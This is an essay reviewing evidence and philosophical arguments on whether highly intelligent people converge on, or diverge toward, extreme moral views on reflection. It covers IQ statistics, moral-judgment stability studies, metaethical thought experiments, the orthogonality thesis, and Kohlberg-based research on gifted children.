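# Intelligence and moral views: whether able people reach different or more extreme moralities on reflection

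## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

Psychologists give people tests of mental ability together with moral questionnaires or dilemmas, and look for patterns in the answers. Philosophers have mostly asked whether reasoners who knew all the facts and made no mistakes would agree about right and wrong. The question here is whether actual people of ordinary ability and of very high ability would still hold different moral views if they all thought carefully about them, and whether the very able would hold extreme views more often.

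The question is difficult largely because "intelligent", "reflective" and "extreme" can each mean several things, and readers can easily mistake a study of one for a study of another.

### Intelligence, and the habit of using it

Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, repeat a much-cited definition of intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience. Most experts accept it, though *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* notes that agreement is not unanimous. The definition has some substance because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on all the others, however different the tasks look. Charles Spearman discovered this in 1904, and when John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 later studies, he found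 the same pattern in every one, with a single general component accounting for around 40% of the differences between people. "Intelligence" and "ability" here both mean that general component, whose cause is still unknown.

IQ, the usual score on intelligence tests, has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, which is roughly the typical distance of a person from the average. Scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, so about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average (85 to 115) and a little over 2% score above 130. An IQ shows where a person ranks relative to others, so a score of 130 doesn't mean that someone is 30% more intelligent than a person who scores 100.

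A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two measurements rise and fall together. Deary and colleagues report that test scores at age 11 correlate at up to 0.8 with national examination results at 16, while childhood scores correlate at only about 0.15 to 0.2 with how long people live. The second correlation is too weak to predict when any given person will die, but the association is clear across a population, where 15 extra IQ points in youth go with a 20–25% lower risk of death and of several major illnesses over the following decades.

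Ability is what a person can do when they try, while cognitive style is how willing they are to stop and think. The usual measure of style is the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Psychologists also use questionnaires on how much people enjoy mental effort (Need for Cognition) and how ready they are to look for evidence against their own beliefs (Actively Open-minded Thinking). Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave all three to 241 people and found no correlation above 0.12 between any two of them. Their five-question version of Need for Cognition was not very reliable, which would lower its correlations with the other two, but "reflective people" in one study may still not be the same sort of people as in the next.

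### Views, and views that would survive reflection

A moral view can be a verdict on one case, a general principle, or anything in between. A person reflectively endorses a view if they would keep it after informed, careful and consistent thought. The standard account of such thought is the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium. A person starts from judgments made while calm, informed and without a personal stake, then looks for principles that would explain them. They also consider rival principles and the arguments for them, and revise their judgments and principles until the two agree.

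The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the full version of the method as "impossibly demanding", and Rawls doubted that anyone could complete it. He also allowed that a person's sense of justice might change radically in the process. So the view someone would endorse on reflection may differ greatly from the one they would give in a survey today, and researchers cannot recruit a sample of people who have finished reflecting.

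### Three meanings of "extreme"

A view can be extreme because few people hold it, because it lies far from the middle of some scale, or because it is unusually absolute or demanding. A view can be extreme in one of these senses but not in another. Nearly everyone strongly agrees that torturing children for fun is wrong, so that view is common even though it lies at the far end of the scale. The view that lying is morally neutral is rare, but someone who held it would choose the midpoint when asked whether lying is wrong. The belief that one must never kill an innocent person, whatever the consequences, is absolute but quite common.

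Researchers have to choose one meaning of "extreme," and the choice affects the result. Chien-An Lin and Timothy Bates, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Cognitive ability predicts economic extremism* (2022), define it as how far a person's economic views deviate from the prevailing centrist ones. That definition makes extremism relative to a time and place, so a person could stop being extreme without changing their mind if the prevailing views moved toward theirs.

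### Averages, spread and tails

Able people could differ morally from others in three ways. Their average view could be different, their views could be more spread out, so that they disagree more among themselves, or more of them could be in the tails of the distribution, where the rare views are. *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reported that abler people endorse moral values less strongly across the board, which is a difference in averages. This finding doesn't show whether abler people's views vary more or whether they hold rare views more often.

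If stances on a moral question follow a bell curve, and a stance counts as extreme when it lies more than 2 standard deviations from the population's average, then 2.3% of people are extreme in each direction.

If ability correlates with stance at 0.2, people at IQ 130, who are 2 standard deviations above average in ability, have an average stance 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations toward the favoured side. Their spread hardly changes (√(1 − 0.2²), or 0.98 of the original). The cutoff on the favoured side is now 1.6 standard deviations from their average instead of 2, and about 5.1% of them lie beyond it. On the other side, the figure drops to 0.7%. A correlation that most psychologists would call small therefore more than doubles the share of the group at the favoured extreme, while about 94% remain moderate.

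If instead the average stays the same and the standard deviation at IQ 130 is 1.2 times as large, each cutoff is 2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67 of the group's own standard deviations from the average, and each tail holds about 4.8% of the group.

The share of people at one extreme is almost the same in both cases, 5.1% if views shift in that direction and 4.8% if they spread out. Counting only radical egalitarians among the very able, for example, would not show whether intelligence pushes people toward equality or just scatters their views. At the opposite extreme the shares are 0.7% and 4.8%, so a claim that able people are drawn to some extreme position also needs a count of the able people at the opposite extreme.

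### Four claims about what intelligence does

People who write about this question tend to rely on one of four ideas, which the model below illustrates. The model is not drawn from any study. Let m be the stance a person would hold at ordinary ability, measured from a neutral midpoint, with positive numbers on one side of the issue and negative numbers on the other. Each idea predicts where the same person would stand with much more ability and time to reflect.

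The convergence claim is that able people would, on reflection, move toward some common point. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, gives the natural reason to believe this, which is that a smarter person should, other things being equal, be better at reasoning and learning, including about morality. Dung also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century became supporters of Nazi Germany. But this observation covers only a small, famous group and a single, monstrous ideology. It is also consistent with able people agreeing on what to reject and on little else.

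If the independence claim is right, the person stays at m. If the amplification claim is right, they move to k times m, where k is greater than 1, so mild supporters become strong supporters and mild opponents become strong opponents. The originality claim is based on the idea that creative people are more common among the able and arrive at unusual moralities in no particular direction. If it is right, the person moves to m plus a random shift.

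| Claim | Where the person ends up | Spread of views among the able | Changes of side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Closer to a common point | Shrinks | Only toward the common point |
| Independence | m | Unchanged | None |
| Amplification | k × m, with k above 1 | Grows | None |
| Originality | m plus a random shift | Grows | Some, in both directions |

If reflection leads able people to converge on one morality, that morality could be far from the present average. Able people would then hold views that most of their neighbours find outlandish, yet agree closely with one another. Finding that many able people hold extreme views therefore doesn't refute convergence unless they also disagree with one another.

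A correlation of zero does not establish independence either. If amplification occurs and equal numbers of people start on each side, their movements cancel out, so the average stays the same and ability does not correlate with stance, even though more people end up at both extremes. If most people start on the same side, amplification moves the average further in that direction and can look like convergence. The spread of views distinguishes amplification from convergence.

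Amplification and originality are harder to tell apart. Amplification with k set at 1.2 gives the second case of the worked example, with 4.8% in each tail. A random shift with a standard deviation of about 0.66 gives exactly the same curve, but about 19% of people have crossed the midpoint, whereas nobody has under amplification. A single survey can't detect this difference, however large it is. Someone has to question the same people at least twice, or otherwise find out where they began.

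More than one of the claims may be true, and different claims may hold for different issues, so evidence for a claim on an economic question is not automatically evidence for it on euthanasia.

Intelligence can amplify what people do as well as what they believe. In this second kind of amplification, a person's values stay the same, but they get better at acting on them. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay arguing that raising human intelligence would reduce the dangers of advanced AI, relies on the general idea that intelligence helps people get more of what they value. The essay considers this good overall, but concedes that people who hurt others, or who sell cigarettes and leaded petrol, could do more of that too. Its sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, illustrates the worry with a three-year-old who wakes up with an adult's strength. The child would be a disaster, but would do little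 damage if they had also gained an adult's self-control.

A moral questionnaire cannot measure how much ability amplifies the effects of a person's values. Two people with the same cruel opinions and very different abilities would get the same score, though one might do far more harm. Biographies of able people who did terrible things show what their ability accomplished, but usually leave it unclear whether ability had anything to do with their values.

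### Too few very able people

Most studies of intelligence and morality include few highly intelligent people. The two British studies behind Dolan's report had 1,320 participants in total. A representative sample of adults that size would include about 30 people with IQs above 130 and about two above 145.

Thirty people are too few to examine the tail of a distribution. If extreme stances were no more common among them than among anyone else, we would expect an average of 0.7 people beyond the cutoff on a given side. With the correlation of 0.2 from the worked example, we would expect one or two. Chance could easily produce either count in either case. Estimating spread is not much easier. A standard deviation estimated from 30 people has a standard error of about 13% of its value, so a true increase of 20% could go unnoticed, and an apparent increase of that size could be due to chance.

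A large general sample can still yield a solid correlation, but that correlation mostly describes people with IQs between 85 and 115, who make up two-thirds of the sample. Using it to make predictions about people with an IQ of 145 assumes that the relationship stays linear well past the point where the data become sparse. The effect could level off above some threshold, or a new pattern could begin there, and a sample of 1,320 ordinary adults would not reveal either.

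Researchers can get round this by recruiting from programmes for gifted children, university departments and demanding professions, where able people are concentrated. But then differences other than intelligence might explain an unusual morality. A professor of philosophy, for example, differs from the average adult in education, politics, income and taste for argument as well as in IQ.

### Stated views and considered ones

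Surveys record what people think when they answer, and some answers hardly reflect a view at all. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, asked how strongly they thought the agent should or should not do it, and asked again about a week later. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.66. About 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% switched between "should" and "should not".

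Reflection was not responsible for most of the changes in people's moral judgments. People who had changed their judgment once were more likely to change it again in a third round, as one would expect if they were wavering rather than reaching a settled conclusion. Only about 16% of participants said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas, and those people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

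Answers to other moral questions are not much more stable than answers to trolley dilemmas, whose strangeness may contribute to the instability. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard survey of general moral concerns, were about as changeable as answers to dilemmas. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked just over 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some pairs over three to five sessions. People contradicted their earlier choices between 6% and 20% of the time, most often when the pair was hard to decide. Some participants seemed to be settling on a simpler rule, while others just varied, perhaps from tiredness or inattention. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested the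 same people with different wordings and concluded that framing makes some moral judgments unreliable.

In the model, originality appears when about 19% of people change sides. Noise alone made 14% of ratings change sides within a week. Researchers who follow people over years have to subtract that background before they can conclude that anyone has reached a new morality.

Careless answers can also distort the comparison of spreads. A questionnaire score averages many answers, so a careless participant's score will fall somewhere near the middle. If less able participants answer more carelessly, their scores will bunch together, and the able will look more extreme for reasons unrelated to morals. There is a faint sign of such a difference in the dilemma study, where higher scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test were slightly less likely to cross the midpoint.

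A direct answer would require recording the moral views of many very able people, and of a comparable group of ordinary ability, before and after long, informed reflection, with enough repetition to filter out the noise. Without such a study, researchers use stand-ins for reflective endorsement, each of which captures part of what Rawls described. They can measure cognitive style and assume that people who habitually stop and think have thought about their morals too, but those people may never have reflected on moral questions. They can present a good counterargument and see which opinions survive it, but surviving one counterargument is far from surviving all of them. They can return to the same people decades later, but people's incomes and social circles change over that time too. They can also study people who reflect on morality for a living, but those people chose the profession, quite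 possibly because of views they already held.

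## A perfectly consistent Caligula: whether ideal reflection leads everyone to the same morality

Researchers can't recruit people who have finished reflecting, so philosophers use imaginary ones. The best known is the "ideally coherent Caligula". Petersen (2016) recounts in *Superintelligence as superethical* that the American philosopher Allan Gibbard used him in 1999 to object to the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Sharon Street later discussed him in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, which is about people who have very strange values but reason logically.

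The historical Caligula ruled Rome for four years and is remembered as cruel and capricious. The imaginary Caligula is cruel but not capricious. He wants as much suffering as possible, and he knows every fact that bears on this aim, including what his victims feel. His beliefs and plans never contradict one another, and he never lets anger lead him to kill someone he could have tormented for longer. He would go on wanting the same thing however long he thought about it, so he endorses his cruelty on reflection as much as a kind person endorses kindness.

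Nobody in this debate thinks well of Caligula, but they disagree about whether he has made a mistake, like someone who thinks that 7 × 8 is 54. If he has, there is something to find out, and abler people might find it out more often. Otherwise, two people can both reason perfectly and still disagree as much as they did at the start.

Some of the disagreement is over words. A reader of Street's paper, commenting on the 2013 blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, says she seems to separate moral reasons from a person's reasons overall. On that reading, one can call Caligula's conduct immoral and still hold that he has no reason to stop. The remaining dispute is over whether he has any reason to care that his conduct is immoral.

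### Arguments that he has made a mistake

Korsgaard thinks that consistency alone is enough to show that Caligula is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) sets out her argument roughly as follows. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. When they decide that it does, they treat the thing they want as worth having, and it is worth having only because a being who can reason has chosen it. So they have to value the ability to reason in themselves and, since other people have it too, in others. A member of the Mafia, for example, cannot justify what he does on principles that hold for everyone, so he fails as a rational agent, and Caligula would fail for the same reason.

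Critics attack the step from valuing things to valuing the person who values them, because something can be a condition of value without being valuable itself. Medicine would be worthless if nobody fell ill, but that doesn't make illness good. Korsgaard replies that her principle is part of being an agent, as giving shelter is part of being a house, so nobody can reject it and still count as fully acting. Gibbard and Street don't accept this. Their Caligula sets ends, picks means and revises his plans, which looks a lot like acting, and he could value his own reason simply because it is his.

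Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), relies less on logic and more on discussion. His argument goes like this:

1. A person has a reason to do something if they would want themselves to do it once they were fully rational. That means having all the relevant facts and no false beliefs, and having worked their desires into a coherent whole.
2. When people argue about what there is reason to do, they are arguing about a single subject. They are not each describing their own psychology.
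3. So if there are any such reasons, all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances.
4. There are such reasons.

If Smith is right, Caligula cannot be both fully rational and content to stay as he is. Part of Smith's evidence for convergence is that argument has narrowed disputes that once looked permanent, such as those over slavery and the subordination of women. Where a dispute persists, he thinks, one side has often taken its morals from a religious authority instead of thinking freely with other people. He also considers a successful criminal who sees no reason to take anyone else into account. Smith calls him intellectually arrogant for giving no weight to the disagreement of nearly everyone else who has thought about the question.

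Street rejects step 2. She holds that a claim about reasons is true or false only from a particular person's practical point of view, so Caligula and his victims aren't contradicting each other. Someone could also accept the first three steps and reject the fourth, and Smith admits that without convergence nobody would have reasons of this kind. The history of abolition doesn't settle the matter, because abolition took wars, laws and boycotts as well as arguments, and most people who grew up afterwards absorbed the new morality without weighing it against the old one.

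Derek Parfit didn't want to derive reasons from desires, even ideal ones. According to Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter*, he thought that just as we can see that 1 + 1 = 2, we can see that we have a reason to avoid future agony, whether or not we care about it now, and some reason to spare other people agony too. On this view, Caligula knows what agony is like but fails to see that he has a reason to spare others from it.

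In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit hoped that people would come to agree about such things, and claimed that they would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the non-moral facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and escaped distorting influences. His view depended on this claim, because he conceded that if people still disagreed deeply under those conditions, it would be hard to maintain that any of them could recognise moral truths. In much of the book, he tries to show that Kantians, consequentialists and people who look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject have been climbing the same mountain from different sides.

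The obvious objection, which Farnam Street also reports, is that Immanuel Kant and Jeremy Bentham disagreed about what we ought to do, and neither was ignorant or confused. Professional philosophers are still divided. Parfit sometimes argued that dissenters didn't really dissent. In *What Matters about Meta-Ethics?*, Schroeder complains that Parfit did this to him. Schroeder had granted that some apparent counterexamples to his own theory had intuitive force and had tried to explain that force away. Parfit took this as a sign that Schroeder did not really accept the theory. If admitting a difficulty counts as agreement, it is hard to see what evidence could count against a prediction of agreement.

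Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who start from the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, say more precisely where reason leads. According to Gibbard's review of Parfit's *On What Matters* in the London Review of Books, Sidgwick held that moral knowledge ultimately rests on intuition, and that intuition supports utilitarianism once we make it coherent. One of Sidgwick's intuitions was that, from "the point of view of the universe", no one person's good matters more than anyone else's.

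In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that we have grounds to distrust our preference for ourselves and our families because evolution easily explains it. They find concern for strangers who will never repay us harder to explain this way. They think this concern comes from a general ability to reason, which helped our ancestors survive and also happens to let us do higher mathematics.

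Someone like Street could deny that impartial concern escapes the evolutionary explanation. Sympathy for relatives and allies evolved, and people's dislike of arbitrary distinctions could extend it to strangers without anyone perceiving a moral truth. Impartiality also doesn't rule out Caligula's aims. He could agree that a slave's agony counts exactly as much as a senator's, or his own, and want all of them to suffer as much as possible. To show that he is mistaken, de Lazari-Radek and Singer need the further premise that suffering is bad in a way that gives everyone a reason to prevent it, and he would reject that premise.

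### The man who doesn't mind about Tuesdays

Our horror at Caligula makes it hard to tell whether we are judging his reasoning or recoiling from him. Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is cleaner because the man in it harms only himself. He cares about his own pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that he will feel the pain and how bad it will be, and when Tuesday comes he minds it as much as anyone would. Parfit thinks he is still irrational. If so, a preference can be a mistake even when it doesn't rest on a false belief or bad inference, and Caligula's could be such a mistake.

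Street replies by describing in detail one version of this person, whom she calls Hortense. As Petersen retells the story, Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic, knowing that on the day she will be horrified and cancel. So she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the appointment, and on Tuesday she will know every detail of the plan. Hortense is therefore either incoherent in a familiar way or two people taking turns in one body.

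Another version, Indy, has an odd evolutionary history that lets him feel Tuesday's pain with the detachment of a Buddhist monk, so it doesn't make him suffer. His preference is coherent, but it no longer looks crazy. We can make sense of both Hortense and Indy without believing that a coherent preference can be mistaken.

Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, objects that Indy, unlike the man Parfit described, avoids suffering as everyone else does and just happens not to suffer on Tuesdays. Chappell offers him a choice between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, when a machine will convince him that it is Wednesday so that his usual calm doesn't protect him. If he picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to Tuesdays, but if he picks Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit's man.

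Chappell seems to be right about Indy, but his argument rests on an intuition, and Street can answer that any animal that evolved to avoid injury would have that intuition.

Even if the intuition is correct, more facts and better logic won help the Tuesday man, because he already has all the facts and makes no errors of logic. Someone could have an extraordinarily high IQ and still lack whatever lets the rest of us see that the day of the week doesn't matter. So there could be moral truths that able people are no better at finding than anyone else. To show that intelligent people would agree on these truths, Parfit's side needs the extra premise that recognising reasons is part of intelligence or grows with it. Petersen cites a later paper by Smith that gives this premise some support. It concludes that no clear line separates theories of rationality that apply only to how people reason from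 theories that also apply to what they want.

### Arguments that he has made none

The classic argument that someone like Caligula can be rational comes from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), although Hume wasn't writing about Caligula. Hume argues that reason deals in truth and falsehood, and that a preference is neither true nor false because it doesn't describe anything. A preference can therefore be contrary to reason only when it depends on a false belief, or when the person chooses means that won't work. In Hume's example, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. On this view, Caligula is not irrational, because he has no false beliefs and chooses excellent means.

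Petersen turns this into a dilemma about changing a final goal, something a person wants for its own sake. If some standard makes the new goal better than the old one, meeting that standard was the person's real goal all along. If there is no such standard, the change is arbitrary. Either way, the person has not learned what to want.

Parfit rejects the premise that preferences cannot be mistaken. He thinks they respond to reasons, much as beliefs respond to evidence, and can respond badly. A follower of Hume will ask how recognising a reason could move someone who has no related desire, and neither side has an answer that satisfies the other.

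Hume could still predict a good deal of agreement among reflective people. He thought that humans share a capacity for sympathy, and that they correct for their own position by taking up a common point of view when they judge one another. The agreement would come from this shared nature, so no argument would lead a Caligula without sympathy to the same views.

Street's theory has the same structure. As *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010) summarises it, a person has a reason to do something if doing it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other normative judgments. Whether it does depends on what the person valued to begin with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Street accepts that the coherent Caligula would therefore have reasons to torture people for fun.

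Her argument for accepting this consequence is evolutionary. Natural selection shaped our basic values by favouring those that helped our ancestors reproduce. If moral truths exist independently of us, our values would match them only by an enormous coincidence, unless perceiving those truths helped our ancestors reproduce. She thinks biology offers better explanations of our values than that. De Lazari-Radek and Singer deny that the argument applies to every moral belief, because they think reason gave us at least one that evolution can't explain.

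James Lenman shares much of Street's outlook but is more troubled by Caligula. He thinks that deliberation is something people do together, which rules out torture for fun because they couldn't justify it to one another. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Caligula's failing is political rather than a flaw in his reflection. Street herself later explored a way to make ethics objective. In work from 2016, she suggested that morality would have a claim on everyone if it solved a problem that every agent faces, and she proposed attachment and loss as that problem. Anyone who cares about something, including Caligula, can lose it. Her solution, which draws on Buddhism, is to identify with a point of view that loss doesn't threaten and from which compassion follows. Her argument depends on the large assumption that every agent needs this particular solution, and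 critics worry that such an impersonal standpoint would estrange people from their own lives.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias's *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008) considers real people rather than imaginary ones. Defenders of moral truth usually explain disagreement away by saying that the parties have different factual beliefs, are biased, or are reasoning badly. Doris and Plakias argue that if none of these explanations works for a real dispute, we have grounds to think the dispute would survive ideal reflection.

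Doris and Plakias take one example from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who found that white men in the American South approve more than northerners do of answering an insult with violence. When Nisbett and Cohen sent employers letters from a fictitious job applicant who had killed a man in a fight over his fiancée, southern firms tended to reply more sympathetically than northern ones. Doris and Plakias doubt that northerners and southerners disagree about the facts, or that either group reasons worse. They also describe a study in which Chinese participants were less inclined than Americans to condemn officials who framed an innocent man to prevent a riot.

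A defender of convergence will reject the premise that no error remains. A man may fight over an insult because he believes that others will prey on him if he doesn't, which is a factual belief and may be out of date. The people in these studies also answered without long reflection, as people usually do in surveys. So Doris and Plakias have found disagreements with no visible error, which is weaker than finding disagreements that survive reflection. But Smith and Parfit can't keep assuming indefinitely that there is an error nobody has identified. Neither study compared people by ability, so the disagreement might be smaller among very able people, or just as large.

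### The same dispute about machines

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means something like skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. His standard example is an extremely capable machine that wants only to make paperclips. Because the thesis is about what is possible, it leaves open how intelligence and goals are related in actual people. More intelligent people tend to have fewer criminal convictions, for example, but the thesis could be true even if better values explained the whole difference.

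Petersen argues that a superintelligent machine might become ethical while working out what its goals are. Nobody can specify a complicated goal completely in advance. A machine built to make paperclips, for example, would have to decide whether to count staples, or clips too small to hold any paper. It would have to settle such questions by looking for the most coherent fit among its possible aims and its beliefs about the world.

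To be coherent over time, a superintelligence would have to cooperate with its future selves. But software can copy and alter itself, so no sharp line would separate its future selves from its descendants, or its own goals from those of its designers. It would end up trying to make everyone's goals cohere, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is. He puts the chance that superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30%, and admits the argument doesn't cover a machine with a simple goal that its makers had fully specified.

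Dung defends Bostrom's thesis against a related argument by Müller and Cannon, who point out that even humans can reconsider their goals and ask whether they are morally defensible. Dung grants that a superintelligent system could know what morality requires and be able to change its goals. But in most situations it would have no reason to change them, because giving up a goal is usually a bad way to achieve it. Someone whose only aim is for their football team to win would not further that aim by having a change of heart that might lead them to join the opposing side.

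Dung's argument works best for an agent with a definite goal. Petersen's works best for an agent that is still deciding what its goal is, and most people are closer to that condition. His example is Scrooge, who comes to value warm cheer over money, and it is hard to say whether Scrooge has acquired a new aim or found a better route to happiness. People with vague aims like his have room to learn. But people devoted to a cause have the motive Dung describes to avoid changing their values, and clever ones may be quicker to notice which books and friends are likely to change them.

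The later steps of Petersen's argument apply less well to humans. Humans don't copy themselves, and Petersen concedes that it is hard to show that the boundaries between human persons are not deep.

### What to expect of real people

In an online discussion of whether the orthogonality thesis holds for humans, one participant argued that smarter people should have more similar values because humans, unlike possible minds in general, share a biology. On this account, many people's values come from a failure to reflect on what they want and how the world works. Blind faith and tribal ideology can take almost any form, but evolution gave everyone much the same basic desires. If smarter people are less prone to blind faith, their values should therefore be closer together. The participant added that rationality might matter more here than intelligence, since some very intelligent people have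 large blind spots.

This argument for the convergence claim assumes only that people share desires and that errors make their moral views differ. It doesn't require moral truth. But errors can also make views more alike, as tribal ideology does within a tribe. If nearly everyone in a country belongs to the same church, able people who reason their way out of its teachings could reach many different views, and would then disagree more than their neighbours do. The same habit of thought could bring people together in a country with many rival sects. The argument therefore predicts convergence between groups more clearly than within them.

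If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, able and reflective people should care less than others about whether someone is a relative or a compatriot, and should disagree less with each other about how much strangers matter. Most people around them would find this morality extreme, in the sense of rare and demanding. Parfit's hope suggests that people would agree most easily about suffering. Smith's version depends on listening to other people's arguments, so able people who talk only to allies may not change their views at all, and whom people talk to could matter as much as their IQ.

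Hume's view also allows for agreement, to the extent that people have similar sympathies. On his account, ability changes moral views mainly by correcting beliefs. Someone who supports a harsh punishment because they think it deters crime may stop supporting it on learning that it doesn't, while someone who wants the criminal to suffer will still support it. A survey that found that able people agree would fit Hume's view as well as Parfit's.

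Street's position implies that people who start with different basic values can keep them through any amount of careful thought. Becoming more consistent might even drive them further apart, which is the amplification claim. Suppose one person cares a lot about family loyalty and a little about fairness to strangers, and another has the reverse priorities. At first both decide hard cases by mood. If they then try to be consistent, each may resolve conflicts in favour of the stronger value and discount the weaker one. They would then disagree more than they did at first, without either of them having reasoned badly.

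Doris and Plakias' examples suggest a more direct test. If the disagreement over honour is due to ignorance or poor reasoning, northern and southern men should differ less at an IQ of 130 than at 100. If it is due to basic values, they should differ at least as much at 130.

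## Gifted children and tests of moral reasoning

If good reasoning leads people toward one morality, very bright children should be closer to it than their classmates. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg developed the best-known theory that implies this, and most research on the morals of gifted children uses his stages of moral reasoning or a test based on them.

### Kohlberg's six stages

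Starting in the 1950s, Kohlberg told boys short stories about moral conflicts, asked what the character should do, and kept asking why. In the most famous story, the wife of a man called Heinz is dying of cancer. A druggist in their town has discovered a drug that might save her, but he charges ten times what it costs him to make. Heinz can raise only half the price, the druggist won't lower it or wait for the rest, and Heinz wonders whether to break in and steal the drug.

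Kohlberg cared more about the reasons people gave for a verdict than about the verdict itself. He sorted these reasons into six stages, and people at any stage could argue for either verdict.

| Stage | What matters | A reason to steal | A reason not to steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (preconventional) | Avoiding punishment | People will blame him if she dies | He'll go to prison |
| 2 (preconventional) | Getting what one wants | He needs his wife | Prison would cost him too much |
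| 3 (conventional) | Being good in the eyes of others | A loving husband would do it | His family would be ashamed of a thief |
| 4 (conventional) | Law and social order | He took on a duty when he married | Society would collapse if everyone did this |
| 5 (postconventional) | Rights, and rules people could agree to | Her right to live outweighs property rights | Fair laws protect everyone, and he can campaign to change them |
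| 6 (postconventional) | Principles that apply to everybody | He should do the same for a stranger | Other patients may need the drug just as badly |

Kohlberg took the idea of stages from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) explain in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* that Piaget thought older children can perform logical operations that younger ones can't, and that Kohlberg looked for similar "justice operations" in moral thought. At stage 3 a child has to see their own conduct as another person sees it. At stage 4 they have to take the viewpoint of a whole society, and at stage 5 to step outside that society and ask which rules its members could accept. Each step requires more abstract thinking than the one before. Kohlberg believed that people climb the stages without skipping any or going back. He also believed that a person's logical development limits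 how high they can climb but doesn't guarantee that they get that far.

This is a version of the convergence claim, since everyone goes through the same stages in the same order and the later ones are supposed to be morally better. Bright children might just advance faster, with everyone else catching up by middle age, or less able people might stop at a lower stage for good. Adults of different ability would end up with different moralities only in the second case. A study that finds gifted teenagers ahead of others their own age is consistent with both.

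Another problem was that Kohlberg's interviews turned up little stage 5 reasoning and almost no stage 6, according to Narvaez and Bock's *Moral Schemas and Tacit Judgement* (2002). Rest and colleagues add that the people Kohlberg interviewed tended to sound like John Rawls, while those interviewed by his critic Carol Gilligan sounded like feminists. This suggests that an interviewer's theory can affect which answers get recorded as advanced, though it might be a coincidence.

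### How the Defining Issues Test produces a score

James Rest designed the Defining Issues Test (DIT) in the 1970s so that people wouldn't have to explain their reasoning. They read six stories, including the one about Heinz, and say what the character should do. They then rate how important each of 12 considerations is to the decision and rank the four most important. Rest wrote most of the considerations to represent a particular stage. He also included a few that sound impressive but mean nothing, to identify people who choose considerations because they sound clever.

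The first choice earns four points, the second three, the third two and the fourth one, but only points for postconventional considerations count toward the main score, the P score. Suppose someone ranks the considerations in Heinz's story like this:

| Rank | Consideration (paraphrased) | Stage | Points available | Points that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the law is blocking someone's most basic claim | 5 | 4 | 4 |
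| 2 | Whether people should uphold their community's laws | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | Which values should govern how people treat each other | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Whether a loving husband would naturally steal | 3 | 1 | 0 |

This person gets 6 of the 10 points for the story. If the other five stories add 3, 4, 2, 5 and 4, the total is 24 out of 60 and the P score is 40%. It would still be 40% if the person had given the opposite verdict on Heinz and kept the same ranking. A newer score, N2, also reflects how clearly a person's ratings separate the higher considerations from the lower ones, and it ignores the verdict too.

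Kohlberg thought the DIT's method was too easy and teased Rest's group that it reminded him of alchemy. They replied that people often can't describe how they reached a judgment, and that recognising a good reason is easier than producing one, so the DIT can pick up understanding that an interview would miss. *Stages of moral judgment development*, an analysis of 55,319 completed tests, found that the order of the stages in people's answers fitted the theory well. This is decent evidence that the test's considerations form a scale. But the higher ones are also more abstract, so ranking them by reading difficulty could give much the same order.

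### The claim that gifted children are ahead

The belief that very bright children are morally advanced is older than Kohlberg's theory. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman began following a large group of Californian children with very high IQs. According to *Individual Differences in Moral Development* (Beißert and Hasselhorn, 2016), he reported that gifted children made moral decisions at a level usually found in late adolescence. Leta Hollingworth, who studied a dozen children with IQs above 180, described them as troubled unusually early by questions about death and about right and wrong. Later writers generalized from such observations that gifted children are morally sensitive.

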